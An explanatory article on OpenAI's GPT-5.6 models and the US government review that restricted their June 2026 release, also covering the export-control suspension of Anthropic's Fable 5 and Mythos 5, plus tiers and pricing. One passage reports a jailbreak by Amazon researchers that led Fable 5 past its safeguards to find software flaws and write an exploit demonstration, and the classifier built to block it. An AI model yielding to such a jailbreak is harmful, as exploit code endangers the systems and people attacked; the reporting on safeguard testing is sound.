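# OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the US government review that preceded its release

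## What is GPT-5.6, and how did its release unfold?

GPT-5.6 is a family of three large language models from the American company OpenAI. These are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and operate software. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access on 26 June 2026 and opened the models to the public on 9 July. The US government requested the initial restriction, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the limited release.

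OpenAI is best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot that had a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to the company's announcement of a ChatGPT update that month. Its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Fox Business in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to ChatGPT, to its programming tool Codex, and to its API, an interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.

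Sol, the flagship, is the most capable of the three models. Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* traces the names to the Sun, Earth and Moon. In this naming scheme, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, the number marks the generation and the name marks a capability tier. OpenAI can update each tier on its own schedule. Codersera's blog post *OpenAI May 2026* dates the previous generation, GPT-5.5, to 23 April, which fits 9to5Mac's count of two months between the releases.

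### Basic concepts

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. At launch, OpenAI charged developers $5 for every million tokens that Sol read and $30 for every million that it wrote. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, Sol can handle 1,050,000 tokens in a single request, of which up to 922,000 can be input (very roughly 700,000 English words) and up to 128,000 can be output. The input can include images, but the output is text only.

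GPT-5.6 is a reasoning model, which means it can produce a chain of thought before it answers, working text in which it tries an approach, catches mistakes and changes course. OpenAI develops this ability through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Users and developers can choose how much the model reasons through a setting called reasoning effort. For Sol in the API, the levels are "none", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max". OpenAI introduced "max" with GPT-5.6. More effort usually produces better answers, but it takes more time and uses more tokens.

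The same model can do much better or worse on a test at a different effort setting, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots curves across effort levels instead of giving single scores. When OpenAI tested a later version of Sol in August, it ran the safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use the chatbot that way. It ran the tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the model could do.

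An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). To fix a fault in a program, for example, an agent can read the code, edit it, run it, see what fails and try again. GPT-5.6 has a setting called ultra that runs several agents, four by default, on different parts of a task at the same time. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post that accompanied the public launch, that ultra uses more tokens in return for stronger and faster results.

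A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for instance, consists of command-line jobs, and BrowseComp consists of questions that require searching the web. A model's score depends on the test conditions, which headline figures do not always make clear. In the text of its launch post, OpenAI credited Sol with a record 92.2% on BrowseComp. The results table further down shows that Sol reached that score with ultra switched on and scored 90.4% as a single agent. Both scores beat every rival in the table, but the lower one is the fairer comparison with another company's single agent. The gap on Terminal-Bench is wider, with Sol scoring 88.8% as a single agent and 91.9% with ultra.

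A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for the preview in June, a fuller one on 9 July and another for the August versions. Outside testers contribute some of the findings, but the developer writes the card and decides what goes into it. OpenAI warned that its figures for older models came from recent versions of those models, so a GPT-5.5 score in the GPT-5.6 card may differ from the one OpenAI gave when GPT-5.5 came out.

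Much of the concern about GPT-5.6 involved computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using one to gain unauthorized access or control. Finding a flaw is often only the start of an attack, because modern software has several layers of defense and an intruder may need to chain several flaws together to get through them. Defenders also need to find flaws to repair them. OpenAI argued for a wide release on the grounds that it judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

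OpenAI made that judgment under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. The framework covers three areas:

- cybersecurity
- biological and chemical weapons
- AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research

It has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. In the edition that OpenAI published in April 2025, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

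OpenAI assigns the ratings itself. It treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and placed all three below High in self-improvement. None reached Critical in any area. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) describes a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity as one that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

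### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- April: Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI and the maker of the Claude models, restricts its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing its hacking ability.
- 23 April: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5.
- 2 June: The US president signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.
- 9 June: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general use; a suspension follows.
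- 26 June: OpenAI begins the limited preview of GPT-5.6.
- 9 July: GPT-5.6 reaches general availability, meaning release to the public.
- 21 July: The role of OpenAI models in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, becomes public.
- 6 August: OpenAI puts updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT.
- 26 August: Detailed reports on the Hugging Face incident appear.
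- 3 September: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organizations.

### GPT-5.6 in December 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most capable public model for about eight weeks, until the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, reported that both did better on benchmarks than the GPT-5.6 models of the same name, at half the price or less. The release tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

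Sol no longer means the flagship, which can mislead anyone comparing generations. In July, OpenAI described Terra as its "model for everyday work". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* applies that description to Sol and presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects.

GPT-5.6 initially remained in OpenAI's products after the newer models came out. The company still offered all three models in the second half of November, according to its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The table shows the status of each model. "Work" is ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer professional tasks.

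| GPT-5.6 model | Newest model of the same name, late November 2026 | Where OpenAI still offered the GPT-5.6 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | ChatGPT, Work and Codex on paid plans from Plus upward; API |
| Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Work on plans from Plus upward; Codex on all plans, including free accounts; API |
| Luna | GPT-6 Luna | ChatGPT for free accounts and the low-cost Go plan; Work and Codex from Plus upward; API |

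ChatGPT moved paying customers on the "Latest" setting to GPT-6, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol kept it. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro also went back to GPT-5.6.

For people on free accounts, however, Luna was becoming the default model, with unlimited everyday text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. Given the size of ChatGPT's free audience, GPT-5.6 may well have been reaching more people in November than any of its more capable successors.

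The Luna in those free chats is a newer version of the model OpenAI released in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), the system card for the 6 August release, covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. Since then, "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either of two models, which have the same ratings under the Preparedness Framework but different results on other tests. Most of the published evidence about GPT-5.6, including nearly all the comparisons with Claude Fable 5, concerns the July models.

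Within months, OpenAI was directing developers from its July flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a newer model. In June the company announced that it would remove GPT-5, a model from August 2025, from the API on 11 December 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By late in the year, but before the removal date, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

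## Why did the US government ask OpenAI to hold the model back?

When the government made the request, officials were worried about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, and the process for checking such models was still being designed. The White House gave no specific reason for the request in its public comments at the time. Unnamed sources told reporters that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, the line of Anthropic models whose hacking ability had alarmed US officials since April.

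### The security concern

An Associated Press report, which ABC News (2026) published as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, traces the alarm to Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was good at finding software flaws. Officials feared that malicious hackers could use that skill to attack critical computer networks. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that they also worried about foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China.

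Much of the risk comes from automation. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes AI models that can find previously unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input. Such a model could let a small group attempt attacks that once required a team of specialists. Because the same abilities help defenders, officials also had a reason to give some organizations early access.

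This was a change of course for the Trump administration. On its first day in office, it had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) recall in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. By the spring of 2026, companies and officials were working together again. On 21 April, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 cyber defense practitioners from across the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). On 5 May, the Department of Commerce announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House's cyber office was also drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI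 forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Some of the president's allies blamed Anthropic for the alarm. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and got everyone worried about "a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth to it.

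### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of argument inside the administration over how strict and how mandatory its testing program should be. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives federal agencies instructions on defending computer systems and on access to new AI models.

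Most of the defensive tasks were due within 30 days, by 2 July. Agencies had to prioritize protecting military, intelligence and civilian government systems. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools could include the most capable AI models.

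The order gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the military, 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could:

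- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access

Under the executive order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described it as a period before public release. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

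The Department of Commerce had only a consulting role in this work, a role that BGR found was missing from the May draft. Commerce was to take part through its National Institute of Standards and Technology. That institute includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, but the order does not mention CAISI. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing that CAISI, a civilian body, evaluate risks rather than the NSA, as SiliconANGLE reported in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

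OpenAI executives said at a briefing on 26 June that the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to WIRED's report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The government therefore had a policy of seeking early access to powerful models, but no settled procedure for getting it when GPT-5.6 was ready.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By then, the government had already taken much stronger action against Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

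Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several technology firms raised security concerns with the White House, but people familiar with the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a message from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had the most influence.

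At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred every foreign national from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

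#### The legal basis

The government acted under export control law, which restricts what American companies may send abroad. The Department of Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

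It is uncertain whether these powers extend to a chatbot. A Harvard Law Review essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the ban to all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

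The larger doubt raised in the essay is whether using Fable 5 over the internet counts as an export. Users send requests and get answers back, but they never receive the model's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The Commerce Department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service that falls outside the export rules.

The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of the model's answers and training another model on them. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. A company raised the same kind of objection in a lawsuit against the government on 23 June. On 18 June, members of Congress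 had written to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about what they called a "significant new application" of export control. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic disputed that Amazon's finding justified a suspension. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others reached similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a separate Amazon document about the risk was misleading because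 GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities.

The government had nevertheless left GPT-5.5 on the market. The 12 June letter did not explain what made Fable 5 different and, according to Gizmodo, did not mention cybersecurity. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) refers to reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had also played a part.

#### How the models returned

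Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's responses. The company said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 the same day, so both companies' strongest new models were then available only to organizations the government had vetted.

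Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, eight days before the public launch of GPT-5.6. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter that ended the suspension records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

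### Who asked OpenAI, and why?

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview began, including at White House meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect officials to approve individual customers. On 24 June, Altman told employees that the government had asked for a limited release, and The Information published the first report of the request the next day.

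#### What the two sides said publicly

OpenAI confirmed the request in its announcement of 26 June. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of partners. It did not name the officials or agencies involved.

The White House revealed less. An official told CNN that it was continuing to work with AI companies on "shared approaches for addressing the challenges of scaling this technology", a statement that did not explain why GPT-5.6 needed a restricted release (CNN report, also published by CP24 as *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request*, 2026). When the restrictions ended in July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026).

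Lutnick had used different language about Anthropic, writing on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements are legally compatible because Fable 5 required a license and GPT-5.6 did not.

#### What unnamed sources said

The more specific explanations came from people who spoke anonymously. One told Axios that the request came from two White House offices (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). They were the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises him on science and technology. Neither is a regulator with the power to license AI models. The 2 June order gave the heads of both offices a consulting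 role in developing the tests and the voluntary framework.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke with Altman about GPT-5.6 on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it, Axios reported. A source later said that CAISI had carried out the testing before the public launch. CAISI therefore had a larger role in this review than the text of the executive order suggests. According to CNN, AI companies were unsure who was in charge because the White House had made the request to OpenAI, while Commerce had issued the order against Anthropic.

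A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. CNN, citing one unnamed source, reported that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The quoted phrase does not specify whether the comparison was with Mythos Preview, from April, or the newer Mythos 5. OpenAI made a narrower claim publicly, calling Sol "competitive with Mythos Preview" on one test of exploiting software flaws.

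Capability does not fully explain the government's choices. On 22 June, days before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized security model that slightly outscored Mythos 5 on a test of reproducing known flaws. Axios noted that it drew far less political pushback than Anthropic's models had. One possible reason is that the update was part of OpenAI's work with security companies and researchers, while GPT-5.6 was for the general public.

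### Did OpenAI have to comply?

OpenAI appears to have had no legal duty to comply. The company described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, and none of the reports mentions an export control letter or any other binding order against GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Trump had also not used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over private industry for national defense.

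The executive order did not create a duty either. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement for releasing them. The White House official said in July that the order bars such requirements, but the text only withholds authority for them under that section. It does not cancel the government's powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court.

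OpenAI could therefore have refused, but refusing would have been risky. The government had just shown that it could force a rival's models off the market within hours, on a legal theory that no court had tested. Lawyers at Spencer Fane argued that directives backed by criminal penalties made the voluntary system coercive in practice. According to a person familiar with the staff meeting, Altman told employees that agreeing was the best way to get the model to a wide audience as soon as possible.

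## How did the restricted preview work, and how did it end?

The preview lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July 2026. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers, officials responded, and about 20 organizations got access to GPT-5.6. The public launch came after more government testing and meetings in Washington. Neither side published the rules, so most of what is known comes from Altman's messages to staff, OpenAI's briefings for reporters and unnamed sources.

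### From the first demonstrations to the preview

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials around late May. A source told Axios that this work started before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it was not simply a reaction to the withdrawal. OpenAI wrote only that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", which could mean anything from a demonstration to hands-on testing.

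Reports differ on when Altman told staff that the government would approve customers. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* gives the date as Wednesday 24 June. According to The Information, which broke the story, Altman announced the limited preview at a question-and-answer session that Wednesday, then added in a memo on Thursday 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The Information's dates are the better ones to use, since other outlets were relaying its reporting.

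Altman also wrote in the memo that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The public launch came exactly two weeks after the memo.

The preview opened on Friday 26 June with all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Partners could use them through the API and Codex but not in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud platform for AI models.

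OpenAI warned the partners that its safeguards might block or delay legitimate requests, and said it would use their feedback to reduce unnecessary interruptions before the wider release.

### Did the government approve the customers?

In its public announcement, OpenAI described the preview customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Read literally, this means OpenAI chose the customers and told officials who they were. But Altman's memo described a process in which officials could keep a customer out by withholding approval.

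At a briefing on 26 June, OpenAI executives said the company had sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The executives said they could not share details of how the White House made its decisions. Roytburg and Nolan also report that OpenAI said the first users had government approval.

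The evidence for approval is therefore strong, and much of it comes from OpenAI. Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's control in a memo to his own employees. He also complained about it publicly on X, writing that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (Reuters, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

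"Picking" may overstate the government's role, since OpenAI drew up the list. But the phrase in the announcement omits that a company needed more than OpenAI's agreement to get access. It is unknown whether officials rejected anyone, or whether OpenAI left some customers off the list because it expected a refusal.

Axios reported that OpenAI had also not expected a limit of around 20 partners at launch.

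### Who got in, and who was shut out?

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI did not name the partners or disclose what kinds of organizations they were. It also reports that roughly 100 companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, about five times as many as had access to GPT-5.6.

The group was also small by OpenAI's standards. Nearly 200 early-access partners had tried GPT-5.5 before its release, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

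Some outside testers are known by name, but it is unclear whether they were among the 20. In its launch post, OpenAI quoted executives from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, and Lovable, a service for building apps, but did not identify either company as a preview partner. The companies could have tested the models before the preview began or after OpenAI widened access on 7 July.

At least one tester had been using GPT-5.6 well before the government began approving customers. Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the design company MagicPath AI, wrote on launch day that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote of a time "when we lost access to 5.6". His quoted post gives no date or reason. The new restrictions may have cut off people who were already using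 the model, or OpenAI may have ended an earlier test for its own reasons.

People who used OpenAI's models only through ChatGPT had no access to the preview, even on the most expensive plans. Neither did developers and companies that were not on the list. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked how to get early access without being famous or working for a Fortune 500 company. Another wondered what the rollout would mean for people outside the United States, and a third expected to wait about three months.

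Customers abroad appear to have had no access at first. Nukta's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on Thursday* describes the first partners as "US-only", which fits WIRED's report that OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. It is unclear how far this expansion got. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, written when the restrictions were ending, still gives the number of partners as about 20.

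### Testing and talks in Washington

When the preview began, OpenAI said the government supported a broader launch as long as the additional testing raised no concerns. Neither side is known to have described any other condition for ending the preview, and this one is vague about what would have counted as a concern.

CAISI carried out the additional tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, and they were still there when news of the clearance came out, a source told Axios. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued its own testing, including attempts by human experts to defeat the safeguards.

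In a CNBC interview on 9 July, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the government that involved Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and said its testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

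In the same interview, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not say what they were. He may have meant changes to the models, the safeguards, the release plan or some combination. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models themselves, and the company did not answer the outlet's questions before publication.

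OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had worked with expert organizations and trusted partners during the preview to strengthen its safeguards. It also said it was taking extra steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions, which directly addresses officials' worries about foreign adversaries. OpenAI did not say that the government had asked for either.

### Who cleared the public release?

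On Tuesday 7 July, an unnamed source told Axios that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced on X that all three models would launch publicly on Thursday, adding, "We're expanding preview access globally now." AFP reported that the company gave no further details, so it is unclear how many customers gained access in the last two days of the preview or whether they still needed individual approval.

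News outlets disagreed about who had made the decision, though they cited the same Axios report. Holmberg credited the White House, while The Decoder's report on the Thursday launch and The Next Web credited the Department of Commerce. The updated Axios report attributed the approval only to "the Trump administration", without naming an official, and mentioned Commerce as the home of the testing center.

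The White House denied that there had been any approval. An official told Axios that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. By 9 July, however, OpenAI was saying that it had a green light from US government leadership, according to Smillie.

Both sides had reasons to describe events as they did. The administration's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, and admitting to an approval would have made the voluntary system look like licensing. OpenAI could point to a government review to reassure customers and explain why they had to wait.

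The White House's account is probably right about the law, since no known order required OpenAI to wait, but it describes what happened poorly. OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request, submitted customers' names and launched only after officials had finished their additional tests. An informal message that officials had no further objections would fit both accounts, because it would have worked as a clearance in practice even if nobody signed one.

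In Anthropic's case, one letter imposed the controls and another ended them. No similar document for GPT-5.6 is public, and there may not be one.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, with access spreading worldwide over 24 hours. Officials had been looking at the model for about a month before the preview began, so the whole process took roughly six weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* said the release had taken less than the 30 days mentioned in the executive order, which is true only if the count starts with the preview. The order's 30 days end when trusted partners get a model, so OpenAI's earlier demonstrations had roughly filled them, and the preview was additional time.

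### What was never published

Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have made public:

- the names of the approved partners, or of any that officials turned down
- the criteria for approving a customer
- the results of CAISI's tests, or the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet
- the "many changes" OpenAI made during the talks
- any written request, clearance or list of conditions

Critics pointed out to Roytburg and Nolan that there was also no published way to appeal a refusal. A company that did not get access could not have known whether officials had objected to it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

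Some secrecy was predictable, because the executive order called for classified hacking tests and detailed results could help attackers. But CAISI does publish evaluations of other models. On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 launched, it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model that covers hacking ability and safeguards. The report compared the model's overall capabilities with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The public got no equivalent report on GPT-5.6, a far more capable American model that CAISI had just tested.

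OpenAI's own documents do not provide the missing information. In the introduction to its 9 July system card, OpenAI credits "expert humans and external testers" with looking for weaknesses but does not mention the government's review.

### Was GPT-5.6 the first model cleared this way?

The Next Web called the arrangement "the first of its kind for an American frontier model" (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time). Whether it was the first depends on which part of the process counts.

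Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also given officials early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing. Rozen (2026) reported this in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*, citing a LinkedIn post by OpenAI executive Chris Lehane. There is no sign that officials approved GPT-5.5's customers or that OpenAI waited for permission to release it.

GPT-5.6 was also not the first model to reach the public after a government decision. Fable 5 had returned on 1 July with the government's open approval. But it had been on sale for three days before its suspension, so the government was allowing its return to the market rather than deciding on its first release.

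Mythos 5 is a closer comparison, because its own list of government-accepted organizations dates from the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. The Next Web claimed more specifically that no American lab had previously put a frontier model behind a "state-approved roster", but by these dates GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 tied for first.

| Model | First release in 2026 | Government's role | Public access after government action |
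|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April, to the public | Early access for security testing | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, to the public | Export controls from 12 to 30 June | Returned 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | Export controls from 12 June; approved organizations from 26 June | Not intended for general use |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, to about 20 partners | Requested a limited release, approved partners and tested the models | Launched 9 July |

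Axios reported, more narrowly, that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. That claim holds up better, because Anthropic itself chose to limit Mythos Preview in April, and the government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only after they were out. GPT-5.6 also appears to be the first American frontier model to go from a government-approved customer list to an initial public launch. Calling it the first "cleared" model goes too far, because Fable 5 came back eight days earlier and the White House denies having cleared GPT-5.6.

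## How do Sol, Terra and Luna differ, and what do they cost?

At launch, Sol cost developers twice as much as Terra and five times as much as Luna. All three models can reason, use tools and work as agents, so the choice depends mostly on how hard the task is and how much a good result is worth.

### What each tier is for

Earlier OpenAI families used suffixes such as "mini" and "nano" for their smaller models. OpenAI says Sol roughly corresponds to the model without a suffix. A developer who requests "gpt-5.6" without naming a tier gets Sol, the most expensive one. For the smaller sizes, endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna for GPT-5 nano.

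The version numbers in that list differ because OpenAI updates each tier on its own schedule. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* shows the new Sol on sale alongside GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, recommends Luna for high-volume work. Companies can also combine the tiers. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the example of a legal technology startup that could use Terra or Luna to read handwritten memos and a more expensive model to analyze them. For programming, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests having Sol make a plan and Luna write and test the code.

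LMMarketCap, a site that tracks AI models, lists the same context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and output limit for Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol's knowledge cutoff is 16 February 2026, so it has to get newer information from a web search or from the user.

### How close do the smaller models come to Sol?

Sol's lead depends heavily on the task. The table shows results from OpenAI's launch post, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

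| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve programming problems in real software projects | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 59.4% |
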